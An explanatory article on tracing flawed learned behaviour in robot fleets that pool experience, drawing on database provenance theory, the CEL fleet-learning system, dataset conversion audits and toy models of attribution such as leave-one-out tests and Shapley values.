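# Tracing flawed behaviour in robot fleets that pool what they learn

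## What does it mean to trace a robot's learned behaviour to its source?

Fleet learning lets many robots improve from one another's experience. Each robot records what it senses and does, and a central system combines the recordings into shared instructions or a shared control program. Every robot in the fleet receives the result, including robots that contributed nothing, so mistakes spread in the same way as improvements. Tracing a learned behaviour means working back from something the robots do to the recording they learned it from, and then forward from that recording to every robot and file it has affected.

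### Robot 17

Suppose a company has 96 robots packing phones into boxes. A force sensor in robot 17 has drifted, so the robot now grips each phone with 25 newtons of force when 10 would be enough. The phone is undamaged, it lands in its slot and the lid closes, so the operator marks the episode a success and the recording goes into the fleet's pool. A few weeks later, all 96 robots grip too hard. By then a technician has replaced the sensor at a routine service, and robot 17 passes every hardware test.

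The setting borrows from the real fleet of 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), where operators also label each episode only as a success or a failure. The hard grip is fictional; the real robots push the phone into its box. As in the example, though, the real written criteria for a well-packed phone set no limit on force. They cover the order of the steps, the placement of the parts and the closed lid.

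Automatic labels can also miss a crushing grip. One success test in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), a Google study, checked only whether the gripper's fingers had stopped short of closing completely, so a crushing grip passed as easily as a gentle one. The robot arms in the study started with identical hardware but wore unevenly, until the gripper fingers differed in shape from arm to arm. Levine and colleagues welcomed this variety because a network that learns from many slightly different arms copes better with each of them. An oddity in one machine is therefore normal in pooled data and often useful, but it becomes a problem when the network learns the wrong behaviour from it.

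The stored record of what robot 17 perceived and did in that episode is a *trace*. It is a *corrupted trace* because robots that learn from it learn something wrong. A trace can be corrupted unintentionally, by a faulty sensor, a bad label or an unsafe shortcut, or through deliberate tampering. Robot 17's label was correct by the rules the operator had, which is a good part of why nobody noticed.

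The fleet learns a *policy* from its traces. A policy is the model that turns a robot's observations into actions. In the systems relevant here, it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs movements.

*Provenance* is the record of where an item came from and what happened to it afterwards. For the bad episode, it would include the robot, the date, the operator who labelled it and any program that edited the file. *Lineage* is the chain of derivations that links an item to its sources and to everything later made from it. For example, the episode went into a training run, the run produced a version of the policy, and robot 60 downloaded that version. *Attribution* means estimating which training data caused a behaviour, and is usually done because nobody kept the lineage.

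Attribution is needed even when records are complete. Perfect lineage would show that robot 17's episode went into the faulty policy, but it would also show that thousands of harmless episodes from the other 95 robots did. Records narrow the list of possible sources, and someone still has to work out which episode led the policy to learn the grip.

### Where the pooled experience sits

Google ran the best-known early experiments in 2016. In the grasping study, between 6 and 14 arms at a time made more than 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, and a single network learned from all of them. That October, *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) described three further experiments. In one, robots learned by trial and error to reach for targets and open doors. They sent records of their actions and the outcomes to a central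 server, which used them to improve a network, and each robot downloaded the updated network at regular intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) reports that two robots learned to pull a door open in about two and a half hours, and that the final policy then succeeded in all 20 trials. In another experiment, robots pushed household objects around a bin and together built one model that predicted what their cameras would see next. In the last, a person guided each robot's arm through opening a door before the robots practised on their own.

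Ten years later, the largest training run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* used 96 robots. Łysoń (2026) reports in *Amazon ma już milion robotów* that Amazon has a million robots and wants to use their experience to teach others.

An auditor of such a fleet has to determine where the experience is physically stored. *Pooled memory*, the experience that several robots share, comes in three forms.

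**Stored episodes** are the traces, kept more or less as the robots recorded them. An engineer can open robot 17's file, replay the video and read the gripper command.

**Merged entries and rules** come from *consolidation*, which combines many entries into fewer, more general ones. Hundreds of packing episodes might become one line, "grip phones at 25 newtons". Anyone can read that line and see that it is wrong, but whether they can tell which robot it came from depends on what information the merging program kept.

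**Policy weights** are the numbers in the neural network that training adjusts. No single weight means "grip phones at 25 newtons". The flaw shows when a robot picks up a phone, but nobody can find it by reading the weights.

A fleet often has more than one of these at once. *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an early case, the guided door experiment. Four robots practised on four different doors and put their attempts into a shared buffer, the "replay memory". Other programs read from the buffer continuously and trained one policy, whose weights sat on a central server. The buffer held only the latest attempts, so an old attempt could drop out while its effect stayed in the weights. An auditor who came after that would find the learned behaviour but no record of the attempt that produced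 it.

### What an audit has to answer

Tracing a flawed behaviour involves three separate questions: which source taught the flaw, which robots have it now, and what someone must remove. People tend to treat these as one question, but finding a single robot with the flaw answers only a small part of them.

The source of a bad grip could be identified as robot 17, the force sensor in robot 17 between two service dates, or a labelling rule that ignores force. Each answer leads to a different repair. If the company blames the whole robot, it throws out months of good episodes recorded before the sensor drifted. Blaming only the sensor leaves the labelling rule in place, so it can still approve bad grips from other machines.

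Which robots hold the flaw depends on *redistribution*, the step that sends the pooled memory or the updated policy back to the fleet. Robot 60 may have the hard grip without ever having packed a phone, while a robot that spent those weeks in the repair shop may still run an older, harmless policy. A robot can also hold the flaw without showing it. If robot 80 only folds shirts, it can carry the same weights as the others for a year before anyone hands it a phone, so a count based on watching the robots work will be too low.

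Removal is the hardest of the three. Deleting robot 17's episode from the store doesn't change weights that have already learned from it. Rolling every robot back to last month's policy removes the hard grip, but also everything useful the fleet has learned since. And if robot 58's sensor had drifted in the same way, an engineer could correctly identify robot 17's episode, delete it, rebuild the shared memory from scratch, and still get the same grip.

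### Where, why and how

Database researchers studied a version of this problem well before robots shared much of anything. Their results come from work on tables and queries, not robots or trained models, and apply to some forms of pooled memory far better than to others. But they distinguish several meanings of the question "where did this come from?"

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Data Provenance*, warned that copying and transforming databases typically loses this information. They used a small table of composers to split the question into where a value in a result came from and why a row is in the result at all. Bach and Handel were both born in 1685, and Mozart in 1756. A query for every composer born before the average year, which is about 1709, returns Bach and Handel. The "1685" in Bach's row comes from his entry in the original table. Bach's presence in the result, however,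 depends on Mozart, who does not appear in it. Without Mozart, the average falls to 1685, nobody was born before it, and the result is empty.

*Where-provenance* is the place from which the system copied a value. *Why-provenance* covers the sets of inputs that are each enough to produce a result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) makes these ideas precise using a travel website with one table of agencies and their phone numbers and another of tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns BayTours and its phone number. BayTours has two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. Either tour, together with the agency's own row, is enough to put BayTours in the answer. Each sufficient set is called a "witness", so BayTours has two witnesses.

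Witnesses matter for removal. Deleting only the Santa Cruz tour will not remove BayTours from the answer, because the Monterey witness remains. The same applies to robots 17 and 58. A plain list of everything that contributed (which Cheney and colleagues call "lineage", a narrower sense than the one above) would include both tours but would not show that either was enough on its own.

*How-provenance* adds the way the inputs were put together. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, who suggested the name in a footnote, write it as ordinary algebra. Every input gets a letter. Multiplication means that the query used two inputs jointly, and addition means that they were alternatives. In their worked example two results draw on the same two inputs, *r* and *s*, so a list of contributors cannot tell them apart. The algebra can:

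- one result has the expression 2*s*² + *rs*
- the other has 2*r*² + *rs*

If *r* turns out to be unreliable, we can set it to zero in both expressions to see which results still hold, without running the query again. One expression becomes 2*s*², so *s* alone still supports that result. The other becomes zero, so its result must be discarded.

| Kind | Question | Travel website | Robot fleet (invented) |
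|---|---|---|---|
| Where-provenance | From which place did the system copy this value? | The number came from the phone column of the BayTours row | The "25 newtons" in a shared rule came from robot 17's episode |
| Why-provenance | Which sets of inputs are each enough for this result? | The BayTours row with the Santa Cruz boat tour, or the same row with the Monterey one | Robot 17's episode, or robot 58's |
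| How-provenance | In what way did the inputs combine? | BayTours row × (Santa Cruz tour + Monterey tour) | Average of 10, 10 and 25 newtons, with the 25 from robot 17 |

The robot column describes three merging programs. One copies a setting from a single episode, one adopts a rule as soon as any successful episode supports it, and one takes an average. Simple source labels stop working for the average. If two healthy robots gripped at 10 newtons and robot 17 gripped at 25, the merged entry is 15, a force no robot ever used. There is no original for where-provenance to identify, because the program computed the number rather than copying it.

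*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) describes what to keep in such cases. In its example, a department has salaries of 20, 10 and 15, which total 45. If the labels attach only to whole records, the database needs a separate total for every combination of employees that someone might later delete. Three employees give seven combinations, and ninety-six robots with one entry each would give about 8 × 10²⁸. The paper's method instead stores the sum unevaluated, with the label *p*₁ on 20, *p*₂ on 10 and *p*₃ on 15. Setting *p*₃ to zero changes the total to 30. The same method works for the grip, because an average is a sum divided by a count. Keeping both expressions and setting robot 17's label to zero in each lowers the merged entry from 15 newtons to the correct 10.

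Even inside a database, two queries can return identical answers but differ in their where-provenance. Cheney and colleagues show this with an agency name that appears in both tables, where the recorded origin depends on which table the programmer used in the query. An auditor therefore needs the merging program as well as its output. ProvSQL, a current extension for the PostgreSQL database, leaves where-provenance off by default because recording it adds overhead to every query.

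For a fleet, then, the fit depends on the form of the memory. Stored episodes are ordinary records, so labels on them work as they would in any database. Merged entries can keep their provenance if the merging program follows fixed rules, such as averaging, and is built to save the expression along with the result. Policy weights are harder to trace because each small training adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous ones, so the final weights are neither copied values nor a sum of independent contributions. An engineer cannot set robot 17's contribution to zero in a finished network and recover the network that the other 95 robots would have produced. The direct way to test robot 17's influence is to retrain without its episodes and see whether the new policy still grips too hard. This is called a *leave-one-out test*. Even this test can mislead if other robots have already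 picked up the hard grip from the shared policy and recorded their own successes with it.

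## How does a robot fleet pool its experience and send it back?

In a fleet that keeps learning, the robots record new episodes using a policy trained on their old ones. Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI released one such system, Collective Experience Learning (CEL), in October 2026. It ran the 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Following one episode through CEL shows where robot 17's hard grip would enter and what an auditor could still recover at each step.

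CEL starts from a policy that people have already taught. For each task, engineers train a general-purpose robot model called π₀ on human demonstrations. Robots then attempt the task while people watch and take over when something goes wrong, and the engineers train the model on those corrections too. After that, people provide no more demonstrations or corrections.

CEL leaves the human data out of the pool it builds afterwards. If a demonstrator had squeezed the phones, an auditor searching the pool would find robots repeating the habit but not the demonstration that started it.

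### The robot acts

The robots are two-armed AgiBot G2s with one camera on the head and one on each wrist. While working, a robot sends a cloud server three images and 16 measurements covering the seven joints in each arm and the two grippers. The server runs the policy and returns 30 actions, about one second of movement. Each action consists of 16 numbers, including a command for each gripper.

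Suppose robot 17's force sensor reads too low. The policy receives a reading that suggests a loose grip and commands a tighter one. The recording pairs that command with camera images that could have come from any robot in the fleet. It also contains the sensor's wrong reading, so the grip looks normal. An auditor would have to notice that robot 17 needs a stronger command than other robots to reach the same reading. That comparison requires recorded force readings, and the team does not specify whether the real robots' gripper measurements include them.

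Every request to the server carries identifiers for the station, the worker, the episode and the step. A *worker* is the running program that controls a robot, and a *station* is that robot's fixed place in the fleet. The server's reply repeats the identifiers and adds the version of the policy that chose the actions.

If a worker crashes, the system starts a new one with a new identity at the same station. For example, during the 96-robot run, robot 20 lost the link to a motion sensor at 11:24 and was collecting episodes again at 11:37 under a different worker identity. Anyone tracing an episode from its worker identity to a physical robot therefore needs a registry that links the two.

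CEL has such a registry, which keeps the entries of retired workers and marks them as dead. The team describes it as part of the running system and doesn't say whether anyone saves it after a run. They could evidently match episodes to robots, though, because an appendix plots all 9,834 episodes from the run, with a separate timeline for each robot. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes, while robots 6 and 7 mostly failed.

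The identifiers already block one kind of corrupted trace. After a restart, an action that the server computed for the old worker can arrive late. The new worker discards it because it carries the wrong identity. If the new worker carried out the action, the recording would pair it with the wrong images, and the policy would learn from the mismatch without any error message. This check doesn't catch a drifting sensor, since all of robot 17's identifiers are correct.

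### The operator labels the result

When the episode ends, an operator marks it as a success or a failure and resets the table. A phone packaging episode takes two to three minutes and contains about 3,500 recorded time steps, which all share that one label. Under CEL, the policy can imitate any action from a successful episode but never imitates those from a failed one.

This filter stops flaws that make the task fail. If robot 17 gripped too loosely and dropped its phones, its episodes would count as failures and the policy would not copy them. Robot 17's hard grip passes the filter, and training does not penalize it, because the goal is to make success labels as likely as possible. A policy that grips too hard scores the same as a gentler one that succeeds equally often.

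The written criteria for some of the other tasks do cover side effects. Moving the vase by more than 2 cm is a failure in flower arrangement, and so is poking the table in stool assembly. An operator can see both happen, but too much force on an undamaged phone is much harder to see. Adding a force limit would help only if someone measured the grip with an instrument other than robot 17's own sensor.

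The team scored its final tests by the same criteria, so a policy could do very well in them while gripping every phone too hard.

### The episode goes to the cloud

A computer at the robot site assembles each episode and uploads it as one record after the operator labels it. A typical phone packaging record is 1.58 GB and includes worker and episode identifiers. If the worker crashes partway through an episode, the unfinished episode is lost, so an auditor can't use the pool to study the moments before a crash.

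The record goes into the memory of a *training worker*, one of the programs that update the policy. Each training worker has a rolling buffer of 350,000 frames, in which new successes replace old ones. The settings specify one training worker per four robots, so a 96-robot fleet would have 24 of them, together holding about 2,400 phone packaging episodes. The fleet finished about 24 episodes a minute, so a successful episode from the morning would have left the buffer by the end of the day. Its effect on the policy would remain, as in the 2016 door experiment.

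Each training worker also keeps a copy of its episodes outside the buffer, so that it can reload them after a crash. After every eight new episodes, it writes them to permanent storage in a file called a *shard*. The shards use LeRobot, a common format for robot data.

The appendices give the size of the buffer and describe the storage hardware, but they do not list the fields in a shard or state how long the team keeps each one. A shard may well contain the worker identity, the policy version and the operator's name, but an auditor would have to open one to find out. At least the worker identity was available to save, because every episode arrives with it.

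Other systems plan for longer storage. *RLinf-USER*, a related system for training robots, has a persistent buffer from which researchers can reuse historical data.

### Failures decide which successes count most

CEL uses failures to choose which successes a robot policy learns from, whereas most policies that learn from successes could sample them at random. When an episode fails, the system takes a clip of up to three seconds, ending about a third of a second before the recording stops. It leaves out the last few frames because they may show what happened after the task had gone wrong.

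The system then searches the buffer for successful episodes that include a similar moment. It turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and joint positions. An alignment algorithm finds the stretch of each successful episode that best matches the failed one, frame by frame and in the same order. The matching stretch can be up to twice as long, to allow for slower robots. The system keeps the ten closest matches and adds 30 frames on either side of each.

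Training uses chunks of 30 consecutive actions. Every chunk *i* has a priority *w*ᵢ, which changes each time a failure retrieves a set of matches:

*w*ᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ = *ρ* · *w*ᵢ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ + Σ |idx(*A*ᵢ) ∩ *R*| / *H*

Here *n* counts the retrievals, *A*ᵢ is the chunk, idx(*A*ᵢ) is the set of frames it covers and *H* is the chunk's length, 30. The sum runs over the matching segments *R* from retrieval *n*, and each fraction is the share of the chunk that lies inside a matching segment. The team set *ρ* to 0.88, so the system reduces the old priority by 12% and then adds the share of the chunk that the latest failure retrieved.

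The probability of sampling a chunk is its priority divided by the total for all chunks in the buffer:

*P*(*i*) = *w*ᵢ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. If the next failure retrieves all of it, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. If the failure retrieves only half, the priority rises to 0.94, and if it retrieves none, the priority falls to 0.44. One retrieval can make a chunk more than three times as likely to be sampled as one that arrived at the same time but was not retrieved. A chunk that every failure retrieves in full would approach a priority of about 8.3.

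Suppose a phone slips out of robot 60's gripper. The system looks for successes that resemble the moments before the slip and finds robot 17's firm grip among them. Camera images and joint positions show little about whether robot 17 gripped too hard. Robot 60's failed actions never enter training, but its failure makes robot 17's bad example more influential.

A list of all the episodes used in training would not show how much a given episode counted. To work that out, an auditor would need either a log of the priorities or enough material to recalculate them, including the failed episodes, the contents of the buffer at each retrieval and the order in which the failures arrived.

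The failures may be the hardest part to obtain, since the team describes them as temporary queries. According to 紫牛新闻's *机器人不用人教了，96台“教学相长”把活干成？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system stores the seconds before a failure separately and marks them as weak points for the whole team. The report does not specify how long they are stored, so the two descriptions may be compatible. The shards might also include failed episodes, since the team writes only that they contain the new episodes.

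Some developers deliberately keep failures in their data. AGIBOT's public dataset, AGIBOT WORLD 2026 Theme 3, includes failed runs, disturbances and human corrections along with the successes.

### The new policy returns to the fleet

The cloud servers load new policy weights after every 500 training steps. The robots in this deployment get their actions from the cloud instead of running the policy themselves, so an engineer can change the whole fleet's behaviour by replacing the policy on the servers. Each reply from the cloud includes the policy version, so an engineer can use saved replies to find which robots were using a faulty policy and when. If the robots ran the policy on board, the engineer would need a record of every download to find this out.

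Frequent updates create many versions of the policy to check. In tests with 16 robots, updating every 500 steps gave a success rate of 86.7% at phone packaging, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500, so a company has a practical reason to update about every 500 steps. Training workers save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at different points in training. If the company keeps them, an auditor can have a robot pick up a phone with each one and find roughly when the hard grip appeared. The auditor can then start with the episodes that were in the buffer shortly before that point.

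The identifiers help less once other robots have copied the hard grip, because each new episode correctly carries the identifier of the robot that recorded it, not robot 17's.

### How well it works

The team tested CEL on five tasks with real robots. They ran 120 trials of each policy per task, 60 on each of two robots that had collected none of the training data. The table gives the success rates for the largest fleet that trained on each task.

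| Task | Robots in training | Before CEL | After CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The gain in flower arrangement was one extra success in 120 trials, which could easily be chance. Successes in phone packaging rose from 95 to 118, a difference far too large to dismiss as chance. Six people who operated the robots remotely averaged 75% at the same task.

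Small fleets did worse. With four robots, CEL reduced the success rate on phone packaging from 79.2% to 50.8%, and with eight the rate reached only 70.8%. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets had more episodes and more varied ones, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. With 16 robots, replacing the retrieval step with random sampling of the successes lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

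The most relevant result for an auditor is that the improvement reached two robots that had contributed nothing. The team did not plant a corrupted trace to test whether it would spread too, but any flawed behaviour that spread through CEL would take the same route as the improvement.

### Pooling across laboratories

AgiBot's robots were all the same model, worked at one site and used one team's software. Public datasets combine recordings from laboratories that differ in all of these respects. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot, in a collaboration of 21 institutions. It also offers models trained on the recordings. People download the data and models and use them wherever they like, so there is no central server on which an engineer could replace a faulty policy for everyone.

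Training one model on such a mixture requires converting the recordings to a common format. DROID, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations, is a useful example because researchers can download both the original and converted versions. According to Daft, a data-processing tool that can load DROID, the collection contains 76,000 demonstrations totalling 350 hours, all recorded on the same type of arm.

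In the raw version, each episode has its own metadata file. The fields that Daft lists include:

- the laboratory, the building, the date and the person who collected the data
- the serial numbers of the robot and its three cameras
- whether the demonstration succeeded

If one arm turned out to have a faulty joint, an auditor could search for its serial number and pull out everything it had recorded. The search would need to allow for differences in format. In Daft's sample, the serial number in one older episode is 295341-1325882, while those in later episodes from other arms start with "panda-".

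The converted version uses RLDS, a format suited to training. According to DROID's *Exploring the Dataset*, it keeps smaller camera images, the robot's positions, the commands and the written instructions. The metadata for a whole episode is only two file paths, one to the original data file and one to the folder of recordings. An auditor can follow a path back to the serial number, as long as the raw episode still exists.

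Released raw data can be incomplete. After releasing its raw data, the DROID team realised that it had missed 20% of the episodes while blurring faces and copying files. The converted version was complete. The team expected to fix the problem within days, but until then nobody could use the public raw data to investigate the missing episodes.

Each further conversion can lose information. In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) converted the raw DROID data to version 3.0 of the LeRobot format, which packs many episodes into shared files and describes them in structured metadata. An engineer can still trace an episode's origin if the metadata marks where the episode begins and which robot recorded it, but can't remove a bad episode just by deleting a file.

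Conversion can also remove the information needed to interpret the numbers. In *ActionABI*, Attri audited 35 public datasets in LeRobot format, 15 of which came from Open X-Embodiment. In all 15, generic motor numbers had replaced the descriptive names of the action fields. Several other datasets in the audit kept descriptive names, so the LeRobot format does not require this change.

The names matter because laboratories record actions differently. Nine of the 15 datasets stored each action as a change from the current position, and three stored velocities. Another was documented as storing target positions, but the robot's movements fitted changes in position better. The remaining two had missing or mismatched documentation.

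Grippers cause even more confusion. In datasets from ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, a value of 1 means that the gripper is open. In several Open X-Embodiment datasets, the same value is a command to close. A programmer who combined them without checking could teach a robot to let go when it should hold on. The original recordings would all be correct, but the conversion would corrupt them. An auditor could inspect every robot involved and find nothing wrong. To catch this kind of error, provenance has to include the conversion program.

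Attri's software tries to recover the lost meanings from how the robots moved, and it gives no answer when the evidence is unclear. Attri could check it against 139 documented details for the 35 datasets. The software gave a definite answer for five, all correct, and no answer for 115. For most of the other 19, it gave a partial answer.

Attri also tested the software on recordings from a simulator, where the right answers were available. When it had to give an answer, the software matched commands to the right axis of movement 80% of the time and correctly identified whether the sign was reversed 84% of the time. It got the scale right only 31% of the time, partly because the simulated arm moved about 60% as far as its commands specified. On a real robot, a weak joint that moves less than commanded could similarly be mistaken for a different unit of measurement, though Attri ran no tests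 on physical robots.

The software returned no answer about grippers for any real dataset, so anyone who needs to know whether a 1 meant open or closed has to find the original laboratory's documentation.

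## Why can pooling make the origin of a flaw unrecoverable?

When a dataset has lost the explanation of its gripper values, the laboratory that recorded them may still have it. Pooling can make the origin of a flaw harder to recover than that, and sometimes there is no single origin. This can happen in four ways: different inputs can merge into the same result, several robots can teach the same flaw, healthy robots can copy a flaw and record it again, and correct recordings can combine to teach something wrong.

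### Different inputs, same average

In a toy model, four robots share one setting for grip force. After each shift, every robot sends a server the number of newtons it would add to the setting, and the server adds the average to the setting. One day the average is 2. The four updates may have been 0, 0, 0 and 8, which would suggest that one robot has a serious fault. They may also have been 2, 2, 2 and 2, perhaps because the phones the robots handle have become heavier. If the updates are whole numbers and never negative, 165 different combinations average to 2, and nobody can tell from the average alone which one occurred.

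Cleverer analysis of the average would not help. According to the *data processing inequality*, a result from information theory, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. In symbols, if *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*, written *X* → *Y* → *Z*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Let *X* be the identity of the faulty robot, *Y* the four separate updates and *Z* their average. Suppose exactly one of the four robots is faulty, with each equally likely. The faulty robot always sends 8 and the others send 0. Identifying the faulty robot takes 2 bits of information, and the separate updates contain both. The average is 2 whichever robot is faulty, so neither it nor anything an auditor computes from it alone contains any information about which robot is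 at fault.

The inequality only sets an upper limit, and merging doesn't always lose all the information about a fault's origin. Suppose one of four robots has a fault that would add 4 newtons in robot 1, 8 in robot 2, 12 in robot 3 or 16 in robot 4. The fault would raise the average across the four robots by 1, 2, 3 or 4 newtons, and the size of the increase would identify the faulty robot.

The inequality also doesn't limit an auditor who kept a separate record of the source. A log of each robot's upload contains information that never passed through the average, so the auditor can recover both bits. Even a record of which robots were working can help. If the average is 2 whenever robot 4 works and 0 whenever it is in the repair shop, robot 4 is the likely source.

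### Several robots teach the same flaw

In a toy model, a flaw appears once the pool holds at least 20 flawed episodes. Robots A, B, C, D and E supply 10 each, and no other robot supplies any. A leave-one-out test on robot A leaves 40 of the 50 flawed episodes, so the retrained policy still has the flaw. The same happens for the other four, so the tests identify none of the five robots as a source.

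Removing two robots leaves 30 flawed episodes, and removing three leaves exactly 20, so the flaw disappears only when the auditor removes four. An auditor who already suspected these five robots and tried removing each one, then every pair, then every group of three would retrain 25 times without seeing any change. Without suspects, the auditor would face about 3.3 million possible groups of four in a fleet of 96 robots, and only five of those groups would stop the flaw if removed. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that finding the true effect of removing a group generally requires a full retraining each time.

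Philosophers call this situation *overdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that David Lewis thought of a cause as something that makes a difference to what happens. If several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, no single shot makes a difference, because the victim would have died without it. Lewis thought such cases were relatively rare. They are probably much more common in fleet learning, where engineers pool many similar episodes partly so that the policy does not depend on any one of them.

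A legal test works better here. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes Richard Wright's 1985 proposal that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Robots A and B together supply 20 flawed episodes, enough to produce the flaw, but B's 10 would not be enough alone. Robot A is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other four robots.

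Chockler and Halpern quantify a similar idea in *Responsibility and Blame*. In an election won 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. In the toy model, the auditor would have to remove three other robots before robot A became decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/4.

These quarters add up to more than 1 across five robots. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, instead divide the whole effect among the contributors. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied them to training data. Their formula leaves a constant open, and setting it to 1/*n* makes the shares add up to the total:

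*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over every group *S* of robots that excludes robot *i*. *V*(*S*) is 1 if a policy trained on the group's data has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, though *V*(*S*) is usually defined as the policy's performance. C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of groups of the same size as *S* that exclude robot *i*.

Robot A changes the outcome only when it joins a group of exactly one other flawed robot, raising the total from 10 to 20. There are four such groups, and each adds 1/4, so the sum is 1. Dividing by five robots gives A a share of 1/5. Adding the robots in random order gives the same share, because the flaw appears when the second robot joins and each of the five is equally likely to be second.

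Calculating the shares was easy because the rule was known and all five robots were alike. With real training, the auditor would have to train a policy on each group's data to see which groups produce the flaw. Five robots form 31 non-empty groups. If each training run took seven to eight hours, as in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training all 31 policies would take about ten days. Every additional robot doubles the number of groups, so nobody could do this for a fleet of 96.

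Knowing the threshold would remove the need for training, but computing the Shapley values could still be hard. The toy model is a *weighted voting game*, in which each robot has as many votes as it has flawed episodes. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) notes that computing exact Shapley values for such games is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in a broad class of counting problems. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) gives an efficient method for computing a related measure, the Banzhaf index, when the players have only a few different weights.

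In practice, people estimate Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou add the sources in a random order, retrain after each addition and record how much the result changes. They stop early once more data makes little difference, then repeat with other orders and average the changes. They used Shapley values to compare medical records from 22 British health centres as training data. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age. An unusual group of patients could therefore explain the negative value, even if the records contained no mistakes.

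Shapley values can also mislead an auditor who inspects the highest-ranked robots first. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, analyse a model in which any one example from a cluster of similar examples can provide the whole benefit, so each example's Shapley value is the benefit divided by the size of the cluster. If 50 robots each recorded enough to teach a dangerous flaw, each robot's share of that flaw would be only 2%. A robot that was the only source of a much milder flaw could easily rank higher.

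The shares also depend on what the auditor counts as one source. Suppose robot A crashed halfway through and came back under a new worker identity. If the auditor treated the two identities as separate contributors with five flawed episodes each, robot A's combined share would fall from 20% to about 13%, although it had recorded the same episodes.

### Healthy robots record the flaw again

A flaw can persist after the recordings that caused it are gone. In another toy model, ten robots each record one successful episode per round, and a rolling buffer keeps the latest 30 episodes. At the start, every episode in the buffer shows a gentle grip. The whole fleet switches to a hard grip as soon as the buffer holds three episodes that show one. Robot 17 has a faulty sensor during rounds 1 to 3, and a technician replaces the sensor before round 4.

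| After round | Hard grips from the faulty sensor | Copied hard grips | Gentle grips | Would removing robot 17's episodes stop the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 29 | No flaw yet |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 28 | No flaw yet |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 27 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 18 | No, 9 hard grips remain |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 9 | No, 18 remain |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | 0 | No, 27 remain |

The leave-one-out test works after round 3 but later fails. By round 6, no original trace remains. Robot 17 has three episodes in the buffer, the same number as every other robot, and recorded all three with a working sensor.

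Real copying would be slower and less exact. It might also leave a clue, because a healthy robot that squeezed a phone would record the true force, while robot 17's original recordings would show a normal force. If the fleet saved force readings and an original recording survived, those readings could distinguish originals from copies.

Even with a complete archive, an auditor would have to decide what to do with the later episodes. The auditor could delete robot 17's three original episodes after round 6 and retrain on everything else. The policy would still learn the hard grip from the 30 copies, so the originals would seem to have had no effect. Alternatively, the auditor could go back to round 1, leave out those three episodes and have the robots record new episodes as they learn, in which case the flaw would never appear.

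*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) calls the first approach replay and the second intervention. It proves that replay cannot in general recover the result of intervention, even if the auditor can replay every possible sequence of later data and knows how likely each one originally was. In one example, a learner chooses between two options over two rounds, and replay rates an event as harmful when it improved the final policy.

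The gap is small when each update changes the policy only slightly. There is also an exact method for cases where the learner affects later data only through its actions. The auditor reweights the logged data by how likely the altered policy would have been to take the same actions. This could suit robots, since a policy changes what the cameras see by moving the arms. However, *Learning from Fleet Experience* avoids computing action probabilities for its type of policy and uses a more practical substitute for training. Reweighting also requires the original fleet to have had some chance of doing whatever the altered fleet would do. The toy model fails this condition because every robot gripped hard from round 4 onwards, leaving no new gentle grips to reweight. Rege's results are mathematical, and the examples involve simple choices rather than robots.

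*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) shows that Shapley values also give an exact duplicate the same share of credit as its original, so someone who copied a whole dataset would get half the credit. A robot that copied a bad grip could likewise receive as much blame as the robot that introduced it. The paper proposes a version of Shapley values that accounts for which data derive from which, but an auditor would already need to know this to use it.

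### Correct recordings teach a flaw together

In another toy model, two robots move phones past a vase. Robot A always passes 10 cm to the left and robot B always passes 10 cm to the right. Both routes are safe, but a simple policy that averages the robots' positions steers straight into the vase.

Here the leave-one-out test points to both robots. The policy goes right without robot A's recordings and left without robot B's, so removing either set of recordings prevents the collision. Yet neither robot recorded a mistake, and each one's data would have taught a safe policy by itself.

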